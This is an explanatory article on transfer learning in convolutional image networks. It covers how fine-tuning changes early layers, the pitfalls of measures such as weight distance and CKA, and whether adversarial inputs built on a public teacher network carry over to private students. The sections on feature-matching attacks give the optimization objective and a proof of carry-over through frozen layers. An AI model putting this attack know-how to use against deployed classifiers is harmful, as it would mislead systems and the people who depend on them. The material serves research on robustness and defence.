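# How Much a Network's Early Layers Change in Fine-Tuning, and Whether Inputs Carry Over from Teacher to Student

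## What are a teacher and a student, and what does it mean for an input to carry over?

Transfer learning is the practice of building a neural network for one task out of a network that already performs another. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers by means of adjustable values, its weights, and training is the gradual adjustment of those weights on examples. Developers seldom start from nothing. They take a published network, the teacher, copy its layers, and train the copy on their own and usually much smaller set of examples. The result is a student. (In distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs, the same two words have a different meaning.)

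Anyone can download a public teacher, and one teacher can have thousands of students. Someone who has never seen a particular student might therefore use the teacher to prepare a misleading input and expect it to work on the student too. Whether it does depends largely on how much the copied layers change in further training.

### Filters and representations

Many image networks consist mainly of convolutional layers. Each of these layers has filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along by a pixel and repeats this until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map.

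*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a filter with two weights, [1, −1]. Given a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, it outputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. The output is nonzero only where black and white pixels meet, so the filter detects vertical edges. A layer can also learn the weights without anyone designing them. Starting from random weights and trained on only one image and its correct feature map, the textbook's layer reaches [1.0398, −0.9328] after ten rounds. These weights are close to [1, −1] but not equal, so over an even white area the learned filter outputs 0.107 instead of 0.

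A real layer has many filters, and the next layer takes their feature maps as input. All the numbers that layer K outputs for an input x make up the layer-K representation of x, written T_K(x) in the teacher and S_K(x) in the student.

The first layer of AlexNet, an influential image network of 2012, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colors. A picture in *GaborNet* (2019) shows that most of them resemble Gabor filters, which respond to edges in one direction and look like a few parallel stripes that fade toward the sides. Others are blobs of color. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues remark in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that these patterns are so common that researchers suspect a bug when a first layer lacks them.

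*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) presents evidence against the idea that networks learn edge and color filters because edges and colors help to recognize objects. The paper describes a first layer by its energy profile, which measures how strongly its filters as a group respond to each of the basic patterns, from slow shading to fine stripes, that make up small patches of an image. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with profiles correlated at 0.97 or more. Training on random labels, which left nothing to recognize, produced a profile that correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the one from true labels. Networks whose first layer stayed at its random starting weights performed almost as well as those whose first layer was trained.

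Chowers and Weiss put the cause in the images themselves. For a simplified network they derived, up to a small remainder from the starting weights,

e_i ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / λ_i

where e_i is the filters' response to pattern i, λ_i the strength of that pattern in the training images, η the size of a training step and t the number of steps. The labels do not appear. As t grows, e_i approaches a multiple of 1/λ_i, so the filters damp the patterns that dominate images and amplify the weak ones. Image statistics may not be the full explanation, since *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites work from the 1980s in which networks that saw only random noise still developed edge-like filters.

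Separately trained networks can learn similar filters, but not identical ones. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), the two most active first-layer filters of one network responded to plain black or light blue, but none of the eight most active filters in two other networks did. Unlike these networks, a student starts with the teacher's exact weights.

### Three ways of making a student

Pretraining is the teacher's original training, typically on a very large collection such as ImageNet, which has more than a million labeled photographs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning* describes a developer who wants to recognize 100 types of chair from 1,000 pictures of each. Few of ImageNet's pictures show chairs, but a network trained on them already detects edges, textures and shapes. The developer copies every layer except the last, whose outputs correspond to the old labels, and adds a new last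 layer with random weights and one output per type of chair.

The developer must then decide which of the copied layers may change. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, a study of attacks on students, distinguish three choices for a network of N layers. Training can update the new last layer only, with the other N − 1 layers frozen. It can leave the first K layers frozen and update everything above them. Or it can update all layers, which is full fine-tuning (K = 0). They tried all three on four tasks and obtained these accuracies:

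| Student's task | Teacher | Last layer only | First K layers frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | 98.55% | 98.00% (K = 14 of 16) | 75.85% |
| 1,000 irises | VGG16 | 88.27% | 88.22% (K = 14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | 62.51% | 96.16% (K = 10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| 102 flowers | ResNet50 | 43.63% | 92.45% (K = 10 of 50) | 95.59% |

The face teacher had already learned to tell faces apart, so its student could use the teacher's layers unchanged. The flower student gained most from changing all its layers. The amount of data also matters. Yosinski and colleagues advise freezing layers when there are few examples and many weights, because the student may otherwise memorize its examples.

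In the cats-and-dogs example in *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras software library, unfreezing the copied layers raises the number of weights the student has to train from 2,049 to about 20.8 million. The guide recommends a very low learning rate for that stage, meaning very small steps, because with so many weights and usually few examples, large steps could quickly lead the student to memorize the examples. Full fine-tuning allows every layer to change, though common practice keeps the changes small.

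### Adversarial examples and the hidden student

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest alteration r that satisfies

f(x + r) = l

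while every pixel stays within its permitted range. For AlexNet the alterations averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could hardly see them, and AlexNet labeled the altered pictures in the published sample "ostrich". An attack of this kind is targeted, since it aims at one particular label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

The search is easiest for someone who has the network's weights, which security researchers call white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Attacks through transfer learning combine white-box access to the teacher with black-box access to the student. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the teacher's weights and knows which layers the student's developer froze, but who sees neither the student's weights nor its training data and can query the student perhaps once. An input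 built using only the teacher carries over if it has its intended effect on the student.

Researchers still work with this threat model in 2026. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) applies it to networks that read brain recordings (EEG). The encoder, which is a teacher without its output layer, is public, and its students are private. Since many systems can share one encoder, the paper treats the weakness as a risk to all of them. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes the attacks it defends against as effective even after fine-tuning.

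The attacker cannot simply aim at one of the student's labels, because the teacher does not have those labels. One way around this is to aim at an internal representation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, traces the idea to Sabour and colleagues, who altered one image until its representation at a chosen layer resembled that of a quite different image. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, who turned the method against students, the attacker starts from a source image x, picks a target image x_t and looks for an altered image x′ that solves

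minimize ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖ subject to d(x′, x) < P

where d measures how visible the alteration is and P is the most the attacker will allow. The solution x′ is a matched input. To a person it still looks like the source, while at layer K of the teacher it resembles the target.

### Why a perfect match must carry over through frozen layers

Suppose that a student's first K layers are frozen copies. Write G for everything the student does after layer K, so that its output for any input x is S(x) = G(S_K(x)). Freezing means that S_K(x) = T_K(x) for every x, ordinary or not. If the attacker has achieved T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t), then

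S(x′) = G(T_K(x′)) = G(T_K(x_t)) = S(x_t).

The student gives the altered image the same output as the target. This holds for any G, regardless of how many layers the developer trained on top, for how long, or on what data. It also holds for every sibling student with the same frozen layers. The attacker does not need to know the student's labels. If the student misclassifies the target, it gives x′ the same wrong label.

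The argument holds only if G receives nothing except the layer-K representation. Wang and colleagues point out that in networks such as ResNet50, which contain shortcuts that carry numbers past several layers at once, the argument applies at the end of a whole block of layers. Any running averages must also be frozen along with the filters. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using running averages collected during training, and if those averages keep updating, representations shift even though the filters stay the same.

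In practice, the match is never perfect, because the alteration has to stay small. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same encoder E in the teacher and the student. The attacker's goal is equal predictions for x′ and x_t, but the paper requires only ‖E(x′) − E(x_t)‖ ≤ η for some small η. A small η does not guarantee equal predictions. If G can magnify a difference by a factor of up to L, the outputs may differ by as much as Lη, and the attacker cannot look up L because G is hidden. The paper's results for ten encoders vary accordingly. When the attacker and student used the same image collection, CIFAR-10, the altered images received the target's label 100% of the time on average. When the student's task came from a collection of animal photographs instead, the average was 61%, and the rate for one encoder was 21%.

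### What full fine-tuning leaves open

With full fine-tuning the equality S_K = T_K no longer holds. Let Δ(x) = S_K(x) − T_K(x) be the change that fine-tuning makes to the representation of x. For a perfectly matched input the teacher's part cancels out, which leaves

S_K(x′) − S_K(x_t) = Δ(x′) − Δ(x_t).

The match therefore survives if fine-tuning moves both representations by the same amount, even a large one, and it breaks if fine-tuning moves them apart. No general rule settles which happens, so it has to be measured. A claim that early layers "survive" fine-tuning can mean three different things. It can mean that the weights are close to what they were, which weight distance measures. It can mean that ordinary images have similar representations before and after, which similarity scores such as CKA are meant to capture. Or it can mean that inputs built to produce particular responses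 still produce them, which is the only one of the three that an attacker needs.

A filter of three weights is enough to separate them. Let the teacher's filter be [1, 0, −1], and suppose that ordinary images contain only patches whose brightness is flat or changes evenly, such as (2, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). An attacker notices that the teacher gives 0 both for the flat patch and for (2, 3, 2), which has a spike in the middle, and uses the spiked patch as a matched input. Here are three possible students:

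| Filter | Distance from teacher's weights | Even slope (1, 2, 3) | Flat (2, 2, 2) | Spike (2, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: [1, 0, −1] | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| [1.05, −0.10, −0.95] | 0.12 | −2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| [2, −2, 0] | 2.45 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| [2, 0, −2] | 1.41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The student with filter [2, −2, 0] has very different weights from the teacher, yet no ordinary image would reveal the difference. The spiked patch does, because the student gives it the same response as the slope, not the flat patch. The student with [2, 0, −2] also has weights far from the teacher's, and its response to the slope has doubled, but it still responds identically to the spiked and flat patches. The student with [1.05, −0.10, −0.95] has moved only a little and agrees with the teacher on every ordinary patch, yet its responses to the spiked and flat patches differ by 0.1. In a single filter, this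 error cannot exceed the distance between the student's and teacher's weights times the size of the spike, which is 0.12 here, though later layers can magnify it.

The example proves only that the three meanings are logically distinct. Plain training on only slopes and flat patches would not produce the first two students, because each update to such a filter is a weighted sum of the patches it has processed, and no weighted sum of those patches gives the required change. Real images are less regular, but ordinary and built inputs differ there too. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, and *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) calls such noise very unlikely in natural images. A high similarity score over a thousand photographs may give no information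 about those pockets.

It is also unsafe to infer from carry-over that layers are unchanged, because even networks with no common teacher share some weaknesses. When Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to mislead one network, the images caused a 20% error rate in a smaller network trained separately, while stronger random noise caused no errors. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images built using public CLIP models, which relate pictures to text, also mislead closed commercial systems, and suggests that the alterations act on concepts that many networks represent similarly. Shared pretraining does seem to contribute to carry-over. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), it strongly affected whether an attack on one fine-tuned detector worked on another. To attribute carry-over to the copied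 layers, an experimenter needs to compare the student with a network that never had them.

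## How is change in a layer measured, and when do the measures mislead?

A layer can have millions of weights, so researchers usually summarize the change that fine-tuning makes to it in a single number. The simplest such number is the absolute weight distance. Let W be the layer's weights in the teacher and W′ the same weights in the student. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference,

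‖W′ − W‖_F = √(Σ (w′_i − w_i)²),

which means squaring the change in every weight, adding up the squares and taking the root. The relative weight distance divides this by ‖W‖_F, the size of the teacher's weights. Neither calculation needs any images.

### Large layers seem to move farther

The absolute distance grows with the number of weights. The first convolution of ResNet-50 has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in three colors, or 9,408 weights. A late convolution in the same network has 512 filters of 3 by 3 over 512 feature maps, or 2,359,296 weights. Suppose that fine-tuning moves every weight in both layers by exactly 0.001. The distances are

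0.001 × √9,408 ≈ 0.097 and 0.001 × √2,359,296 = 1.536.

The late layer seems to have moved 16 times as far as the early layer, though training affected all the weights alike. A chart of absolute distances would therefore wrongly suggest that the early layers were more stable than the late ones.

Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of weights solves this problem and gives 0.001 for both layers. The relative distance also solves it, but depends on the initial size of the weights. If a typical weight is 0.1 in the early layer and 0.02 in the late one, the same step of 0.001 is a relative change of 1% in the early layer and 5% in the late one. All these versions also count every weight equally, even though a weight that multiplies a feature map of zeros can change a lot without affecting the output.

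### Batch normalization separates weights from outputs

In ResNet-50 and many other image networks, a batch normalization layer comes directly after each convolution. It turns a filter's response z into

γ (z − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over many images, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns. Doubling all the weights of the filter doubles z, but it also doubles μ and σ, so the output stays the same. As *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) points out, the scale of such weights has no meaning for the function that the network computes. Only γ, β and the direction of the filter matter.

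Weight distance can badly misstate how much a filter has changed in a normalized network. Of the three-weight filters compared earlier, [2, 0, −2] was much farther from the teacher's [1, 0, −1] than [1.05, −0.10, −0.95] was. But after normalization, [2, 0, −2] is equivalent to the teacher's filter, while [1.05, −0.10, −0.95] points about 5 degrees away from it. Ordinary training can change the scale of weights in this way, because many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that in normalized networks, weight decay affects the scale of the weights and the speed of learning but does not constrain the function the network computes. A filter that shrinks by 10% has a relative weight distance of 0.10 but may work exactly as before.

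The scale of a filter's weights affects how fast the filter turns. According to *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate of a normalized layer is roughly proportional to η/‖W‖², where η is the nominal rate. If the weights are twice as large, the same nominal rate turns the filter a quarter as far. One layer can therefore change less than another just because its weights started out larger.

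The cancellation works only if μ and σ change with the filter. If the developer freezes them at the teacher's values, doubling the weights does change the output. The representation can also change while the weights stay fixed. Suppose a patch produces z = 2, with γ = 1 and β = 0. With the teacher's statistics, μ = 0 and σ = 1, the output is 2. If the student's images have μ = 1 and σ = 2, the same patch and filter give an output of 0.5.

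A finished network uses its running averages as μ and σ. During training, each batch of images updates them, typically by the rule

μ_new = 0.9 μ_old + 0.1 μ_batch.

After 50 updates, the teacher's average has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. *Partial transfusion* (2021) explains that networks store these averages as non-trainable weights, so freezing γ and β does not necessarily stop the averages from updating. Some developers keep the old averages on purpose, as *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) tried in fine-tuning.

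Readjusting the normalization statistics can change a student's accuracy a lot, even when the distance between its convolutional weights and the teacher's is zero. *K for the Price of 1* (2018) froze all the filters of a teacher, MobileNetV2, and trained a new last layer for each task. Readjusting the statistics to the new images raised accuracy from 45.0% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, but lowered it from 43.3% to 38.3% on aircraft and from 51.4% to 43.6% on cars. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), which gradually replaces a network's layers with those of another design, also reports that performance depended considerably on when the statistics were recalibrated.

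### Scores that compare outputs

Other measures compare the layer's outputs. An experimenter feeds the same n images to teacher and student and records the layer-K representations in two tables, X for the teacher and Y for the student. Each row corresponds to an image and each column to one of the layer's output numbers, or neurons. The experimenter then centers the tables by subtracting each column's average.

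Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Any reversible linear change to the student's outputs, including rotation, mixing and uneven stretching, leaves the score the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that a score with this property cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, provided the images' representations are linearly independent. The first convolution of ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 numbers for a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels. Few experimenters have that many images, so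 most would have to condense the feature maps first.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It starts from XXᵀ, a table with one entry for every pair of images, which is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the student. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This works out as

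CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

A small case can be worked by hand. Let a layer have two neurons, and let the teacher's outputs for four images be (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). In the student, the second neuron's outputs for images 3 and 4 have changed places, so its outputs are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). All columns already sum to zero. Multiplying out gives

XᵀX = YᵀY = [36, 0; 0, 4] and YᵀX = [36, 0; 0, 0],

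where a semicolon separates the rows. Therefore

CKA = 36² / (36² + 4²) = 1,296 / 1,312 ≈ 0.988.

The student's second neuron no longer correlates with the teacher's at all, yet the score is close to 1.

The table below adds four other students of the same teacher. Its last column is the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) argues for using it. The measure scales X and Y to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the remaining squared differences. The result ranges from 0, a perfect fit, to 2.

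| Change in the student | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs doubled | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The two neurons swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second neuron shrunk to a tenth | 1 | 0.994 | 0.08 |
| First neuron shrunk to a tenth | 1 | 0.199 | 0.85 |
| Second neuron's outputs for images 3 and 4 exchanged | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.20 |

Linear CKA does not change when a layer's representations are rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, when its neurons are reordered, or when a constant is added to a neuron's output. Ignoring these changes is mostly harmless for matched inputs, because representations that match perfectly still match after the same rotation or rescaling is applied to all of them. CCA also ignores uneven stretching, which preserves a perfect match but can enlarge the remaining error of an imperfect one.

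How CKA weights the neurons matters more. The teacher's first neuron has nine times the variance of the second, but it counts 81 times as much in the formula because CKA squares the variances.

### What critics of CKA found

Kornblith and colleagues regard the weighting by variance as an advantage because separately trained networks share their largest principal components, the directions in which their representations vary most. In their main test, they trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random weights and used each score to match every layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the scores based on CCA found it between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time.

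The same weighting makes CKA insensitive to losses in a layer's smaller principal components. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable when it exceeded the difference between two BERTs trained from different random weights. CKA did not detect the deletion until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a simple classifier that used the layer's outputs to tell positive from negative sentences had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where chance is 50%. The Procrustes distance detected the deletion when about 85% of the components were gone. A variant of CCA detected it at about 55%, but it also gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two separately trained BERTs than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same BERT.

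Tests on image networks had similar results. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletions on the first and last layers of ResNet-18, where CKA's threshold averaged 99%. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), vision representations reduced to their top 300 components still had a CKA of 0.972 with the originals.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. CKA could come close to its maximum while the optimized data still lacked information about the animals' task that was present in the recordings. They found that what counts as a good score varies with the measure and the data. On the data they used to compare CKA and Procrustes similarity directly, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA,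 but not the reverse.

CKA can also be low for representations that are nearly the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens if two representations are identical except that one image's point moves further and further away. CKA falls toward

(1/(n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D,

where x is the point's original position and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the representation varies. With 10,000 images, a point of average size and D = 100, the limit is about 0.001. The other 9,999 points have not moved at all. In a more practical experiment they shifted a group of images within the last hidden layer of a classifier, in a direction that did not affect which class the images fell into. CKA dropped to almost 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both versions with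 over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to have a high CKA between its first and last layers, which normally differ, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can rank all distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a CKA criterion if one stretches the large distances relative to the small ones.

Davari and colleagues advised using CKA alongside other measures rather than abandoning it, and wrote that some of the distortions they studied may never occur in many applications. This partly defends the use of CKA in fine-tuning, where the student starts from the teacher's weights and nobody is trying to manipulate the score. It is a weaker answer to the objection about variance, which applies even without manipulation. In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji,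 De Roeck and Oramas avoided linear CKA and tracked fine-tuning with the Procrustes distance and another geometric distance, which gave very similar results. The Procrustes distance also gives more weight to directions of high variance, though less steeply than linear CKA does, as the 0.20 in the table illustrates. CKA is still one of the most widely used scores, according to the 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*.

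### Why scores should not be compared across layers

Many studies report that teacher and student are more similar in early layers than in late ones, and some researchers take this as a reason to freeze the early layers. Goerttler and Obermayer (2024) object to this inference in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations*. They argue that researchers should not interpret the value of a similarity score directly, or compare scores across layers to judge which layers matter.

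In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained a network with four convolutional blocks from random weights, without a teacher. Its early representations still changed less than its late ones. A small change in an early layer is therefore normal for neural networks and is not in itself evidence that the teacher's features suited the new task.

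The representation at layer 40 depends on the weights of layers 1 through 40, so it can change even if layer 40's own weights do not. The first layer's representation depends only on the first layer's weights.

The input images can also raise similarity scores, because two photographs with similar pixels tend to stay similar after one layer, whatever its filters are. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, and found fairly high CKA between their early layers even though the filters looked drastically different. Kornblith and colleagues, using other networks, found much lower similarity between trained and untrained ones, so the size of this effect varies. The optimizer, the rule for updating weights, can also affect similarity. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation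 Learning?*, found that late in training with the popular optimizer Adam, a convolutional network's first-layer representation was more similar to a random one than to its own at the network's best earlier stage. This did not happen with plain gradient descent. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects for the inputs by using regression to remove the part of the similarity they explain. The corrected score still identifies corresponding layers in separately trained networks.

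Using too few images also distorts the score. Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019), in *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, warn that the RV coefficient, which is the same as linear CKA, tends to 1 even for unrelated data when there are many more neurons than inputs. This happens because unrelated random vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions. Both tables of image pairs then have large values on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so they look alike. For p neurons with independent random outputs and n images, the expected score is about p/(p + n), which is 0.9 for 9,000 neurons and 1,000 images. Real outputs are far from independent, which reduces the effect, but early convolutional layers often have the most neurons and so are the most exposed to it. Thompson and colleagues use a version that leaves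 out the diagonal. Using more images also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images.

The remedy that Goerttler and Obermayer propose is to compare each layer with the same layer in a control. The experimenter fine-tunes further copies of the teacher on versions of the task with increasingly random labels. In their 2022 paper, with D classes numbered from 0, the new label is

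y_d = (y + Y) mod D,

where Y is a random whole number from 0 to d. With ten classes, d = 0 leaves the labels as they are, d = 1 moves about half of them up by one class, and d = 9 makes them completely random. The images are the same throughout, as are the network and the number of examples. If the first layer's CKA is 0.95 after fine-tuning on the real task and 0.70 after fine-tuning on random labels, the difference must come from the labels. If it is 0.95 in both cases, the score says nothing in particular about the real task. Such a comparison corrects for layer depth, image statistics and sample size at once, at the cost of training several extra students. It does not alter which directions CKA emphasizes.

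### Ordinary images and built inputs

Experimenters normally compute all these similarity scores on test-set photographs, but an attacker can use other inputs. If the variance of ordinary images along some direction in a layer is 1% of their variance along the main direction, it counts one ten-thousandth as much in the sums behind CKA. Fine-tuning could reverse the layer's response along that direction without visibly changing the score, yet an altered image's effect could depend entirely on it. If ordinary images do not vary along a direction at all, as in the spiked patch example, Procrustes distance and CCA also miss the change.

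*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses CKA to compare networks when estimating whether attacks on one will work on another. This may be a reasonable rough guide if attacks tend to transfer more often when CKA scores are high, but the score alone does not establish that they do.

Despite its faults, weight distance is useful here because it bounds a filter's error for any input. In the ResNet-50 example, the first convolution moved by 0.097. If an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change within a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colors has a norm of at most 0.03 × √147 ≈ 0.36. Before normalization, the teacher's and student's responses to that change can then differ by at most 0.097 × 0.36 ≈ 0.035 at any one position. For a matched input, the limit rises to about 1.2 because the altered image and its target may differ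 by as much as 1 in every pixel value.

A more direct method is to run the built inputs through the student. For a source image x, a target x_t and an altered image x′, the ratio

‖S_K(x′) − S_K(x_t)‖ / ‖S_K(x) − S_K(x_t)‖

is 0 if the match has survived fine-tuning perfectly and 1 if the altered image is no closer to the target than the source was. Unlike CKA, it requires an attack to have been built first, and it applies only to that attack.

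## Are early features general, and does being general mean staying unchanged?

Early layers are often called general. In the best-known test, from 2014, Yosinski and colleagues defined features learned on one task as general to the extent that a network can use them for another. They measured accuracy, not how far a layer's weights move in fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that early layers stay unchanged.

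### The 2014 experiment

Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs each. They trained one eight-layer network, similar to AlexNet, on each half. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of one of these two networks, put new layers with random weights on top, and trained the result on B. They did this with layers from each network, and either froze the copied layers or let them change.

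The control is to copy network B's own layers and reuse them on task B. If accuracy drops even then, the cause cannot be that the features were learned for a different task.

With one or two frozen layers, neither version lost much accuracy. The layers from A worked almost as well on B as B's own, so the second layer appeared to be as general as the first. With three to six frozen layers, the control lost accuracy too, most at four and five. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation. Neighboring layers had been trained together and depended on each other in complex ways, and training new upper layers could not restore that fit while the lower ones were frozen. The loss disappeared when the copied layers were free to change. With six or seven frozen layers, the control had nearly recovered, but the layers from A still did worse. Most of that remaining loss must come from specialization,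 with features that suited A's classes better than B's.

Random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks, since each contains about half of the cat species, for example. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also split the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. With seven frozen layers, accuracy dropped by 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves. Features from the distant task were still better than frozen random weights. With random weights, accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was near chance from the third onward.

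Networks that started from A's layers and could change them ended up 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained only on B, even though they had trained on B for 450,000 steps. Longer training does not explain the gain, because controls that started from B's layers and trained for just as long did not show it. Something from the teacher had therefore survived fine-tuning. But the gain appeared whether the experimenters copied one layer or seven, and accuracy alone does not show what survived. The early filters might have stayed close to the teacher's, or they might have moved far from a starting point that led training to a better solution.

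### Are deeper filters general too?

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) repeated the man-made and natural split with newer networks. ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy on natural classes when all 49 of its convolutional layers were copied from a network trained on the man-made classes and frozen. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, closer to what the 2014 network kept. The deeper networks should have done worse if layers simply became more specialized with depth.

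The same researchers also reversed the experiment in ResNet-18, freezing the late layers and training the early ones. By the reasoning used in 2014, the result would mean that the late layers are general and the early ones specialized. The researchers present this as a challenge to the whole idea of specialized layers. However, the published ResNet curves have no same-task control, so co-adaptation could partly explain them.

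Their main subject is the depthwise separable convolution. An ordinary convolution detects spatial patterns and mixes feature maps in one step. A separable convolution first slides one filter over each map (the depthwise step), then takes weighted sums of the maps at every position (the pointwise step). *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) gives the number of weights for C maps and k by k filters as k²C² in an ordinary layer and k²C + C² in a separable one. With 768 maps and 7 by 7 filters, a separable layer has 37,632 weights in the depthwise step and 589,824 in the pointwise step.

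When ConvNeXt-Tiny was trained on natural classes with every depthwise filter copied from a network trained on man-made classes and frozen, its accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without the copied filters. Shuffling the copied filters among the layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Babaiee and colleagues propose that depthwise filters tend toward the same "master key" sets regardless of dataset, task or architecture.

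The researchers trained a small ConvNeXt on sketches, froze its pointwise layers, and retrained the rest on the same sketches. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.7%. When they froze the depthwise filters instead, accuracy stayed at 66.6%. Because the task had not changed, they suspect that co-adaptation between layers caused the drop, and the test does not show whether pointwise layers are specialized.

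Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the master keys to eight patterns. They replaced each of the 6,624 depthwise filters in a trained ConvNeXtV2-Tiny with af + b, where f is the closest of the eight patterns and a and b are numbers fitted to that filter. Without retraining, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.7%, whereas eight random patterns reduced it to 0.1%. A new network trained with the eight patterns frozen reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training and 82.9% with extra pretraining. According to Lindeberg and colleagues, the patterns closely resemble slight blurs and differences between neighboring blurred pixels, and filters computed from formulas for these blurs and differences work almost as well.

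Something similar holds for ordinary convolutions. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, extracted the main spatial patterns from the filters of VGG networks. From the second layer on, they found the same patterns at every depth, for three filter sizes and three image collections. The mixing weights were also similar across collections for a range of layers but diverged toward the output.

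This changes the 2014 view. The shapes of deep filters can be as general as those of early ones, and any specialization seems to lie mainly in how layers combine feature maps. The master key work gives less evidence about the very first layer, because ConvNeXt begins with an ordinary convolution.

Frozen filters can also work when they are random. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) left all spatial filters at their random starting weights and trained everything else. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35 percentage points of accuracy, but networks with a pointwise step after their spatial filters lost only 3 to 8. The pointwise step can build useful filters out of arbitrary ones by combining their outputs. For example, subtracting the output of [1, 1, 1] from that of [2, 1, 0] is the same as applying the edge filter [1, 0, −1]. In real networks, normalization and other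 operations between the two steps make this less exact.

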